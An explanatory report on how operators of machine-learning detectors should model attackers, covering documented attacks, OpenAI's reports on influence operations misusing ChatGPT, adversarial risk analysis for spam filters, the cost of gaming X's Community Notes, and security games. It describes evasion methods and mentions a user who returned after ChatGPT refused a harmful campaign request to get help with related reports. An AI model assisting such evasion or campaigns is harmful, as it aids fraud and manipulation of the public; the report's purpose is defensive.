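| Malware got past a commercial antivirus product | outside researchers, who published their findings | no confirmed criminal use |
| Copy of a translation model | academics | covered one pair of languages out of thousands |
| Facial-recognition company exposed its data and code | nobody confirmed to have exploited it | an ordinary security lapse came first |
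| Printed patch worn to defeat face recognition | academics | draws attention to the wearer |
| Commercial spam filter evaded | outside researchers | other parts of the system still worked |
| Faked identities at a Chinese government tax office | criminals, who took $77 million | stronger identity checks would have prevented much of it |
| Search results copied from Google | Microsoft, according to Google (Microsoft disputed this) | little visible effect on Google |
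| Voice verification fooled | academics | needed controlled conditions |

Criminals made money in only one of the eight cases. The three academic attacks took place in experiments, and in three others outsiders reported a weakness to the company. Raff and colleagues recommend ordinary measures in most cases, such as stricter registration, random audits of a model's decisions, and digital signatures on training data.

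Their selection, however, excludes relevant attacks that people carried out without an algorithm, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, who taught it to post racist messages. That attack targeted a learned model and did real harm. An operator who wants to know how often models come under attack should count such cases, even though they don't involve gradients.

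Raff and colleagues also estimate when it is worthwhile to harden a model against adversarial examples, given that hardened models usually make more errors on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when z is smaller than A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

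The answer changes greatly if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues expect in cases such as loan fraud. If an attack costs r times as much, the same reasoning limits the acceptable loss of accuracy to r × A × p / (1 − p + r × p). With r = 10, that is 0.095/1.09, or about 0.087, so a hardened model is worth having even if its accuracy falls to 86.3%. Neither figure accounts for training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a hardened model.

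Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should postpone hardening their models. They make exceptions for governments, banks, and suppliers whose models many other companies build into their products. They also think hardening is worthwhile when a model runs on customers' own machines, where an attacker can take it apart, or after a break-in has exposed it.

### What AI companies have reported since 2024

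Companies that run language models see some of what attackers do. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on scams and influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) run by users it has banned.

According to Michigan Public (2024), none of the influence operations in an early report relied only on AI-generated content. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said AI increased the volume of material and improved translations but didn't solve the operators' main problem of getting anyone to see it. He also warned against complacency.

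OpenAI's October 2025 report similarly described cyber activity that followed well-known patterns (OpenAI, 2025). IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company had no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. In February 2026, Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) covered a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The gang used ChatGPT for advertisements, translation between supervisors and workers, and internal reports, but it defrauded its victims in an old-fashioned way, by getting them to make a series of growing payments.

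AI again had a narrow role in a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the operators used ChatGPT for posts promoting a website, but that OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's articles.

Simple methods can still do serious harm. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America with local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Most of the deception was conventional, but CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation's impact five on a six-point scale, higher than any it had disrupted before. Politicians in several countries probably commented publicly because of the campaign.

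The reports also show attackers returning after being exposed or refused. OpenAI exposed one Russian operation in October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described its return, this time with videos made using other companies' AI tools. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user later returned for help editing status reports on the same campaign. Other attackers had begun to remove signs of AI use from their texts before posting them.

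These reports have two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI can describe only the users it caught on its own service, so it sees little of anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The operators' documents are also unreliable. CNA reports that the Russian group asked the model to find incidents it could take credit for. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, internal reports appeared to exaggerate the campaigns' success.

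### The case for assuming the worst

A worst-case attacker knows the defence and chooses the most damaging action available. People who favour assuming the worst case can accept that such attackers are rare, because they have four main reasons to doubt that past incidents are a safe guide.

Attacks that nobody notices leave no record. Suppose a phishing detector's operator eventually discovers about half of 1,000 crude attacks but only 2% of 50 expert ones. The records will show 500 crude attacks and one expert attack. Experts made almost 5% of the attacks but account for only 0.2% of the records. If each expert attack did 100 times as much damage as a crude one, experts caused more than 80% of the harm.

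Attackers also respond to a defence once it is in use. An incident log shows how they reacted to the old defence, so an operator who adds a new one has to guess how they will react to it. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have repeatedly done well in tests. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports defeating seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, one of them only partially.

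Third, secrets about a defence tend to get out. Staff leave, companies misconfigure servers (as the facial-recognition company in Raff and colleagues' list did), and anyone can buy a product that ships with its model inside. Security engineers therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works.

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to take defences against attackers with limited knowledge more seriously. One of their reviewers argued that it is reasonable to rely on a defence that holds against attackers who can only send queries, but not on one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the point, though they would still welcome research on defences against limited-knowledge attackers when those attackers are likely. Facebook's system benefits somewhat from secrecy,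 since spammers can't tell which layer stopped them, but it doesn't rely on secrecy alone.

AI makes expert methods easier to use. Berlin argued in 2022 that calculating an adversarial example is easy, and that the hard part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Language models have since become much better at writing software, so building such a tool probably takes a good deal less effort now. None of OpenAI's reports shows criminals building one with its models, but an operator planning for the next two years should not assume that it still takes as much effort as it did in 2022.

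Worst-case testing is also practical, because a defence that stops a stronger attacker should also stop weaker ones, so one worst-case test can replace many realistic ones. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) apply this reasoning to network intrusion detectors in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They give the attacker full knowledge of the model, though they admit this is highly unrealistic because outsiders can't query such a detector or see inside it. After testing about 2,200 configurations, they found that small neural networks with few input features resisted attack better than larger ones, including those trained specifically to resist it.

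But giving the attacker full knowledge of the model isn't enough to make a test worst-case. elShehaby and Matrawy tried three standard gradient attacks, and an attacker with that knowledge could try others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that real attackers don't compute gradients, by considering a second attacker who runs a similar search with random guesses. In both cases, the strength of the test depends on how hard the testers search for a successful attack.

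### Rules that match a real situation

Even a worst-case attacker has to be bound by some rules, because no detector can withstand every possible action. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers had mostly chosen the wrong rules. They identified well over fifty papers with much the same set-up. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only within a small mathematical limit, often on the reasoning that a person shouldn't notice the change.

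Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that would match different degrees of freedom:

| What the attacker may submit | Real situation |
|---|---|
| a given item, with changes that nobody can notice | they found no compelling example |
| a given item, with any changes that preserve its content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, whose viewers don't mind a worse picture |
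| anything that a person on the spot wouldn't find suspicious | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| anything that carries a particular payload | spam and malware |
| anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone |

The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Many papers justified studying tiny changes by imagining an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. An attacker who wants cars to crash could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over on their own, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that resisting tiny changes makes a classifier better if it recognises ordinary signs less well.

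By their argument, the usual laboratory attacker of a phishing detector is too strong in one respect, because it knows the model's parameters, which hardly any fraudster does. It is too weak in another, because it only makes small changes to a random page, whereas a fraudster writes the whole page and can use any design that still deceives the victim. A detector could do very well in the laboratory test and still fail against the first fraudster who writes a page from scratch.

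The order of moves matters as well. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a model to recognise them. If the defender moves first and can't change the model afterwards, the defence has to withstand any method devised later. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that disputes over several papers were misunderstandings, because neither side had said which order of moves it assumed.

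"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" asks anyone who studies a set of rules about what attackers can do for security reasons to give at least one convincing real example where those rules apply. The paper doesn't rule out work on future threats, and it describes its own examples as sketches. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that it deals mostly with images and with work from before 2018. Its request is still a useful check on a worst-case assumption, because a designer who can't name a situation where the assumed attacker would exist has probably given that attacker the wrong powers.

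### Conditions that favour each assumption

Four conditions help to decide how far an operator can rely on what attackers have done so far.

| Condition | Observed behaviour is a fair guide when | Assume the worst when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | losses are small, numerous and similar | one success could be disastrous |
| Ease of retrying | each attempt costs money or an account and gives little feedback | attackers can test cheaply or in private |
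| Reversibility | the operator can update or withdraw the model within hours | the model is public or slow to replace |
| Incident data | the operator learns of most successes | successes leave no trace |

Average losses stop being a useful guide when one loss could outweigh all the others. A card-fraud team can accept a detector that misses a known share of small fraudulent payments, but it can't accept the same risk on a single $50 million transfer, even if nobody has ever attempted a fraud that large.

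The easier it is to retry, the closer an ordinary attacker can get to the worst case. The fourth-placed team in the phishing contest matched the experts' 70 successes, apparently by submitting thousands of automated attempts. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can do the same without the operator noticing. On Facebook, by contrast, spammers get slow and inconsistent feedback and may lose an account each time they fail, so many never find the best attack.

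Whether a release can be reversed determines whether the operator can fix it after an attack. A company that runs its own spam filter can retrain it when attacks get through. Developers of open-weight models can't recall the weights, and attackers may work on the safeguards for years with tools that don't exist yet. Past attacker behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the attackers such a release will face.

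Of these conditions, operators have the most control over the quality of their incident data. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand, because this gives an upper bound on how common attacks are. If analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen pages that the phishing detector let through and find no phishing, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the passed pages are phishing. This estimate depends on the analysts' ability to recognise a phishing page, and it won't help much against an attacker who needs only one page among millions to get through.

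The conditions for assuming the worst case often conflict. Bulk phishing, for example, causes small losses and produces many complaints from victims, but attackers can easily retry. When the conditions conflict, the operator can make a different assumption for each part of the threat model. It is usually sensible to assume that attackers are skilled and know generally how the defence works, since both assumptions add little work and secrets leak. Assuming that attackers know the exact parameters is reasonable only where they could obtain them. The operator can estimate attackers' budget and persistence from its records.

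Those records will change once a defence succeeds. Raff and colleagues advise most companies to put off hardening their models, but add that once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in for a determined attacker.

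## Forecasting an attack when the attacker's aims are uncertain

Past incidents are a poor guide to how attackers will react when an operator changes a defence. The operator can instead model how attackers choose, using beliefs about what they want and what resources an attack requires to estimate the probability of each thing they might do. The operator can then build these probabilities into the detector.

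### Classification as a game

Most training methods assume that using a classifier doesn't change the data it classifies. Spammers break that assumption by learning to beat a filter once it is in use. In the early 2000s, operators dealt with this by repeatedly rebuilding their filters by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the problem as a game between the classifier and the attacker. They derived the classifier that does best when the attacker also plays as well as possible. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the usual way.

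A full solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Computing one was too hard, so Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns. The builder first trains the filter as if nobody were tampering with the mail. The attacker then finds the best attack on that filter, the builder finds the best filter against that attack, and so on.

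Each step requires one side to know the other's payoffs. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Dalvi and colleagues themselves doubted it was realistic. Spammers don't publish their costs, and an operator would be unwise to publish what a missed message costs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that the solutions are often sensitive to these hidden payoffs. They also argue that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes opponents will do the most damaging thing possible. They don't consider any of their objections decisive.

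### Replacing known payoffs with distributions

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge and models the problem from the defender's side only. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs, then uses them to forecast the attack.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied this to spam with a method they call ACRA. The defender chooses a probability distribution for each of four unknowns: what the spammer gains when a message gets through, what the spammer loses when the filter catches it, what it costs to alter a message, and how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch it. The defender then draws one value from each distribution to create an imaginary spammer and works out that spammer's best attack. After repeating this about 1,000 times, the defender uses the share of imaginary spammers who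 chose each attack as its probability.

A small example shows the procedure without a computer. A spammer gains g from a message that reaches an inbox and loses 5 if the filter catches it. A light rewrite of the message costs 1, and the filter still catches it 60% of the time. A heavy rewrite costs 4, and the filter catches it only 20% of the time. For a risk-neutral spammer, who cares only about the average result, the two options are worth:

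light rewrite: 0.4g − 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 0.4g − 4

heavy rewrite: 0.8g − 0.2 × 5 − 4 = 0.8g − 5

The operator doesn't know g and treats every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely. The heavy rewrite is better for the spammer than the light one when g is above 2.5, which covers 75% of the range. If every spammer has to send something, the forecast is therefore 75% heavy rewrites and 25% light ones.

But spammers can also abstain, for a payoff of 0. A heavy rewrite beats that only when g is above 6.25. A light rewrite would need g above 10, which never happens. The forecast is now that 62.5% of spammers abstain, 37.5% send a heavy rewrite, and none send a light one.

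An operator who left out the option of giving up would expect nearly three times as many attacks as actually occur, and a quarter of the expected attacks would be of a kind that no spammer in the example would choose. The operator would also misjudge the effect of a better filter. Suppose the new filter catches 40% of heavy rewrites, so that they are worth 0.6g − 6. This is not positive for any g up to 10, so every spammer gives up. In the model without that option, every spammer switches to light rewrites instead, and 40% of the messages still arrive.

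Using a single best guess causes a different error. The average value of g is 5, and at that value a heavy rewrite loses 1. An operator who assumed that g was always 5 would forecast no spam, although more than a third of the spammers would attack.

### From the forecast to a filter

ACRA describes a message as a list x of ones and zeros that record which words it contains. An attack a changes some of them. Each imaginary spammer picks the attack with the largest value of

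[U(caught, a) − U(passed, a)] × P(a) + U(passed, a)

P(a) is the spammer's own estimate of the chance that the filter will catch the message after attack a. U(caught, a) and U(passed, a) are how much the spammer values each outcome. The expression is the average of these two values, weighted by P(a) and 1 − P(a), as in the rewrite example.

The values can reflect the attacker's appetite for risk as well as money. Naveiro and colleagues set U = exp(ρ(Y − B)), where Y is the gain or loss, B is the cost of the attack, and ρ > 0 is the spammer's appetite for risk. The exponential gives large gains extra weight. The defender draws Y, B, ρ and P(a) from distributions.

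Let x′ be the message that arrives. With K imaginary spammers, the forecast that somebody who started with x would turn it into x′ is

p(x → x′) = (number of spammers whose best attack turns x into x′) / K

The filter sees only x′, which could be honest mail, spam in its original form, or spam that somebody has altered. It has two possible decisions, block or deliver, and for each decision d it computes

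score(d) = u(d, spam) × p(spam) × Σ p(x → x′) p(x | spam) + u(d, honest) × p(honest) × p(x′ | honest)

It then takes the decision with the higher score. The symbols mean:

- u(d, spam) and u(d, honest) are what decision d is worth to the operator when the message really is spam, or really is honest.
- p(spam) and p(honest) are the shares of each kind in the training mail.
- p(x | spam) is how often spam looks like x when nobody tampers with it, and p(x′ | honest) is how often honest mail looks like x′.
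- Σ adds up over every original x that a spammer could have turned into x′, including x′ itself, sent unaltered.

An ordinary filter of this type uses p(x′ | spam) in place of ACRA's sum. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the operator scores a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A certain spam text makes up 10% of untampered spam. The same text with the word "minutes" added makes up only 0.2% of untampered spam but 2% of honest mail, so an ordinary filter delivers it. Suppose also that the forecast is that 60% of spammers with the plain text would add the word, and that spammers whose text already includes it would leave it unchanged. The sum is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.062, which is more than 0.02, so ACRA blocks the message. ACRA does this whenever the forecast is above 18%, and it then also blocks honest mail with the same text.

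ACRA has the gap shown in the rewrite example. The spammers it models can send a message unaltered, but they can't choose to send nothing, and it estimates p(spam) from old mail. If spam used to be 40% of the mail and 62.5% of spammers gave up, its share would fall to 20%, assuming all spammers had sent equal amounts. A filter that still assumed 40% would block too much legitimate mail.

### The spam experiments

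Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. For each email, the set records which of 54 words appear. They trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different splits. They compared ACRA with naive Bayes, a standard filter that estimates how common each word is in spam and in honest mail and treats the words as independent. ACRA used the same estimates for p(x | spam) and p(x′ | honest), so the two filters differed only in ACRA's forecast of the attack.

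The simulated spammers could add one word that is typical of honest mail. They gained 5 points for a delivered message and lost 5 for a blocked one, with 0.5 deducted for adding the word. As a worst case, they knew exactly how likely the filter was to catch each version. In a second round they could add two words, and Naveiro and colleagues used two more public collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. To save time in that round, ACRA examined only half of the possible original messages.

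| Test mail | Filter | Accuracy | Honest mail blocked | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, untouched | naive Bayes | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Spambase, one word added | naive Bayes | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Spambase, one word added | ACRA | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Spambase, up to two words | naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase, up to two words | ACRA | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
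| Enron-Spam, up to two words | naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron-Spam, up to two words | ACRA | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, up to two words | naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam, up to two words | ACRA | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

The first row comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a later paper by two of the same researchers and two others. Both papers print the 6.8% in the first two rows as 0.680. This must be a misprint, because only 0.068 is consistent with the accuracy. On Ling-Spam, naive Bayes caught no spam but was still 80% accurate, because most of the mail was legitimate.

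ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unattacked mail. Adding a word took spammers little effort, so ACRA predicted that hardly any of them would send a message unaltered. When an honest email looked like unaltered spam, ACRA therefore gave the resemblance little weight and delivered the email. This approach depends on spammers behaving as forecast. A spammer who never adds words might get through more easily than with naive Bayes, and the published results don't cover that case. Simple, low-effort methods were common among the attackers that companies caught.

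The test also favoured ACRA because Naveiro and colleagues centred the defender's distributions on the simulated spammers' true values and made some of those distributions very narrow. The defender's distribution for the spammer's gain, for example, had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges how likely spammers think the filter is to catch them. They shifted the spammers' estimates away from the defender's assumed values in two ways, and compared ACRA with a version that treats the assumed value as certain, as a game theorist would. When the spammers' estimates stayed close to the assumed values, the two did about equally well, and an ACRA filter that allowed for a lot of uncertainty did worse. When the estimates were far from those values, ACRA did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% in one set of tests and above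 87% in the other. They didn't run the same test on gains, costs or the kind of tampering, so it is unclear how well ACRA would work against spammers who, for example, delete suspicious words.

### Where the distributions come from

The forecast in the rewrite example depends heavily on the guessed range of g. If g could run up to 20 instead of 10, the share of spammers who attack would rise from 37.5% to 68.75%. An operator therefore has to say where each distribution came from.

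*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) makes such a forecast for a small Spanish document-management company with 60 staff, using a simplified case with masked data. The attacker is the company's only competitor, which might flood its website with traffic to take its customers. The competitor can launch between 0 and 30 attacks, each taking a day.

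| Input | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attack | €792 | a published price for hiring hijacked computers, €33 an hour |
| Outage caused by a successful attack | about 4 hours | industry reports |
| Profit at stake | €1.5 million | the company's expected profits |
| Chance of detection per attack | 0.2% | expert judgement |
| Cost to the competitor if detected | about €2.4 million | illustrative sums for penalties, lost reputation and suspension |
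| Attitude to risk | strongly risk-seeking | assumption |

Rios Insua and colleagues simulated 1,000 competitors for each level of protection the company could buy. Without protection, every competitor attacked at least 18 times. With the strongest product, which absorbs a terabit of traffic per second and costs €12,000, none attacked. The analysis could show this only because the simulated competitors had the option of not attacking.

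The result for a cheaper product, which absorbs 10 gigabits per second, is harder to believe. With the case's own average figures, only about 3% of attacks would overwhelm that product. An attack would earn the competitor about €1,200 on average and cost about €5,700, mostly because of the small chance of a huge loss if the attack is detected. A competitor who cared only about average profit would not attack, but all 1,000 simulated competitors did. This is probably because the simulation assumes that competitors like risk, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend testing how far the results change with such inputs, but they don't report having done so.

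Operators with a history of attacks can start from counts instead. In the scheme that Banks and colleagues describe, the defender gives each possible action i a starting weight αᵢ and counts how often attackers have taken it, xᵢ. The forecast probability of action i is (αᵢ + xᵢ) divided by the total of (αⱼ + xⱼ) over all actions j. If light and heavy rewrites each start with a weight of 2, and the log has 3 light and 13 heavy ones, the forecast for heavy rewrites is 15/20, or 75%. But the log omits spammers who looked at the filter and went elsewhere. Unless the operator estimates their number separately, the forecast repeats the mistake of ignoring the option to give up.

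### Pricing an attack phase by phase

The cost of an attack is often easier to estimate than the attacker's gain, because an analyst can divide the attack into phases and look up a price for each. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaming Consensus* for Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. An attacker could try to fake this agreement by running accounts that pose as people with different views and using them all to support one note.

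Using X's public data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues estimated that up to 10.7% of the notes scoring below the median could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. That figure covers only the core scoring algorithm, and X has other safeguards. Their cost model for a single note is

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

The cost of training a model to predict how the system will score a note, c_m, is close to zero because X publishes its code and data. The attacker needs n_v ratings, and n_a accounts for each rating that counts. An account costs c_a, about $3 a month for a phone number, and casting a rating costs c_v, about five cents of somebody's time. With ten ratings and one account per rating, the total is 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

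Because accounts make up nearly all of the attack's cost, Selvam and colleagues looked for a defence that forces attackers to own more of them. X now also scores each note using ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the usual one. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each rating that counts, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. Other measures, such as stricter identity checks, would also raise the cost, but they would keep out honest contributors or slow down the notes.

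A cost like this can be used directly in a forecast. If the attack always works and its value to different attackers is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, about 97% of them would find it worthwhile at a cost of $30.50, and none would at $3,000.

Selvam and colleagues assume that the phases don't affect each other's cost, that the price per account and per rating stays the same at this scale, and that attackers lose no reputation because their accounts are disposable. They acknowledge that bulk discounts or the effort of avoiding detection could make the second assumption false.

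The estimate also seems to omit some costs. In the simulation, each fake account first rated 100 other notes to establish its apparent views. At five cents a rating, that adds $50 for ten accounts, more than the accounts cost for a month. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate notes. If an attacker had to pay for the phone numbers throughout, the accounts would cost $180. Automation could remove most of the labour, so the accounts are probably still the main expense, but the total may be several times $30.50.

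Reusing accounts, however, lowers the cost per note. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use them on 100 notes in a month, at about $30 a note, even with the 1% sample. The sampling is therefore a better defence against someone who cares about one note than against a lasting campaign. Against campaigns, X relies more on detecting groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes.

### The computing bill

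With 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) ways to alter a message. ACRA is practical only because Naveiro and colleagues limit spammers to adding one or two words. Even then, the filter must simulate K spammers for each original message that could have produced the one it received.

Checking a random half of the originals reduced accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% to 90.5%, and typically halved the time. Checking a tenth let 37% of the spam through. Spreading the work over a 16-core processor made the calculation almost five times as fast.

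These figures don't account for a drawback of restricting the spammers' options. The forecast assigns zero probability to any attack that the operator excludes to save time, so the filter makes no allowance for that attack, even though a spammer may think of it.

ACRA also needs an explicit estimate of p(x | spam), the probability of seeing a particular message among spam. Naive Bayes provides one, but many modern detectors output only a verdict or a score. Naveiro and colleagues left extensions to neural networks, poisoned training data and multiple attackers for later work.

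### What attackers believe about the defence

P(a), the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked, is the hardest of the four unknowns. In the rewrite example, the improved filter drives every spammer away only if they know it has improved. If they still believe it catches 20% of heavy rewrites, 37.5% of them will keep sending, and 60% of their messages will arrive. They will stop once they notice their losses.

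To forecast P(a), the defender has to think about how spammers see the filter. This depends on how spammers think the defender expects them to behave, which depends on the defender's view of them, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues count the quantities the defender has to estimate at each depth of this reasoning. There are three if the attackers don't reason about the defence, five if they do, and seven if they also consider how the defender reasons about them.

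In practice the defender stops at some level of reasoning. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the defender has no more information to use, and from there on using a distribution that favours no particular value. They also cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

ACRA limits how far it models the defender and attacker reasoning about each other. Naveiro and colleagues calculate the suspicion score that a filter allowing for tampering would give an altered message, and assume that spammers' estimates scatter around that score. This is reasonable for spammers who can test messages on their own accounts, but much less so for someone who gets one attempt and no feedback.

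Even a perfect account of attackers' beliefs would not explain how they decide. In ACRA, every imaginary spammer finds the best attack every time, and the forecast varies only because spammers differ in aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues point out that the defender needn't commit to one theory of how attackers decide. A defender could, for example, assign a probability of one third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who plans one step ahead and one who doesn't plan at all, and then average the three forecasts.

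## Modelling attackers who make mistakes

An operator who wants to allow for attackers' mistakes needs a rule for how often attackers make them. Adversarial risk analysis mostly lacks such a rule. Researchers have tested rules of this kind most thoroughly in games about guarding airports, harbours and wildlife, where the attacker chooses among a few known targets.

### The defender moves first

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has several targets and too few guards to cover them all. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, such as guarding one gate 60% of the time and another 40%. The attacker learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching the patrols, and then chooses a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, give the standard payoffs. If the defender covers a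 target with probability x, attacking it is worth

x × P + (1 − x) × R

to the attacker, where R is the reward if no guard is there and P is the penalty for getting caught. The defender's result has the same form, but the two sides may value a target differently.

Suppose the phishing detector's operator has one review team and two queues, appeals from site owners and reports from users. The team can check only one queue at a time, and anything in the other goes through. If a false appeal goes through, the attacker gains 6 and the operator loses 6. If a batch of false reports goes through, the attacker gains only 3 but the operator loses 9, because the reports damage the training data. A failed attempt is worth 0 to both. If the team spends a share x of its time on appeals, the attacker's expected gain is 6(1 − x) from a false appeal and 3x from false reports. At x = 2/3, both equal 2.

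The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is to set x at exactly 2/3, where the attacker's two options are equally good, and assume by convention that the attacker picks the one that hurts the operator less. Here that is a false appeal, which gives the operator an expected cost of 6 × 1/3 = 2, compared with 9 × 2/3 = 6 for a false report. The justification is that the operator could spend slightly less time on appeals, which would make a false appeal the attacker's better option and would barely raise the expected cost.

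This only works if attackers notice tiny differences and always act on them. Pita, John and colleagues objected in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012) that human attackers may do neither. Many attackers also know little about the defence. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers, who strike often, generally don't watch the patrols for long and put little effort into each attack.

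### Choosing better options more often

Quantal response replaces the perfect attacker with one who usually chooses well. The probability that the attacker chooses option i, which is worth vᵢ to them, is

exp(λ × vᵢ) / Σ exp(λ × vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker takes the best option almost every time.

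Suppose an attacker can get past the phishing detector in three ways. Hosting a page on an exempt site is worth 5 to the attacker, replacing text with pictures is worth 4, and buying an old domain is worth 1. At λ = 1 the three exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. They add up to 205.7, so 148.4/205.7 = 72% of attackers use an exempt site. The operator then tightens the exempt list, which cuts the value of that route to 3.

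| λ | | Exempt site | Pictures of text | Old domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | before the fix | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | after | 33.1% | 54.7% | 12.2% |
| 1 | before | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 | after | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | before | 88.1% | 11.9% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | after | 11.9% | 87.9% | 0.2% |

At λ = 1 most attackers move to pictures of text, whose value hasn't changed. An attacker's average gain falls from 4.68 to 3.64. If every attacker had kept to the same route, it would have fallen to 3.24, so the operator gets only about 73% of the benefit expected without switching.

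If the operator instead makes the pictures route harder, cutting its value from 4 to 2, the operator ends up slightly worse off. Almost 94% of attackers then use an exempt site, and attackers' average gain rises to 4.79. In this model, some attackers had been using a poorer route by mistake, and the fix pushes them towards the best one.

Multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the forecast unchanged, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the payoff scale is known. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of λ between 4 and 16 for payoffs from 0 to 1. Studies with payoffs from −10 to 10 have found values below 1.

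Defenders can also learn from attackers' mistakes. If attackers were perfect, the operator would learn from their choices only that the exempt site was the best route. With erratic attackers, the operator can also infer from the ratio of 72% to 27% that it is better by 1/λ. Wu and colleagues proved that a defender can work out an attacker's payoffs much more efficiently from erratic choices than from perfect ones, but they assumed that the defender already knew λ.

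### Tests against people

MATCH, an algorithm introduced by Pita and colleagues, avoids modelling how attackers decide. It optimises the defender's strategy against an attacker who picks the best option, but limits the damage if the attacker doesn't. The defender's result can fall below the planned result by at most β times what the attacker gives up by choosing badly. With β = 1, if an attacker chooses a gate worth 1.5 points to them over one worth 2, the defender's result is at most half a point below the plan. With β = 0, the defender makes the worst outcome as mild as possible, and a very large β gives the standard solution.

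An online experiment compared MATCH with a defence based on quantal response in a game with eight gates and three guards. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, and earned a bonus for each point. The 363 participants played 8,823 games. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on six, with no clear difference on the other 52.

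One possible reason was that a single λ of 0.75 didn't suit every set of payoffs. Pita and colleagues therefore refitted λ for 15 of the sets and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the 15, and the other seven showed no clear difference. But all 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had already won, so the retest was biased in its favour.

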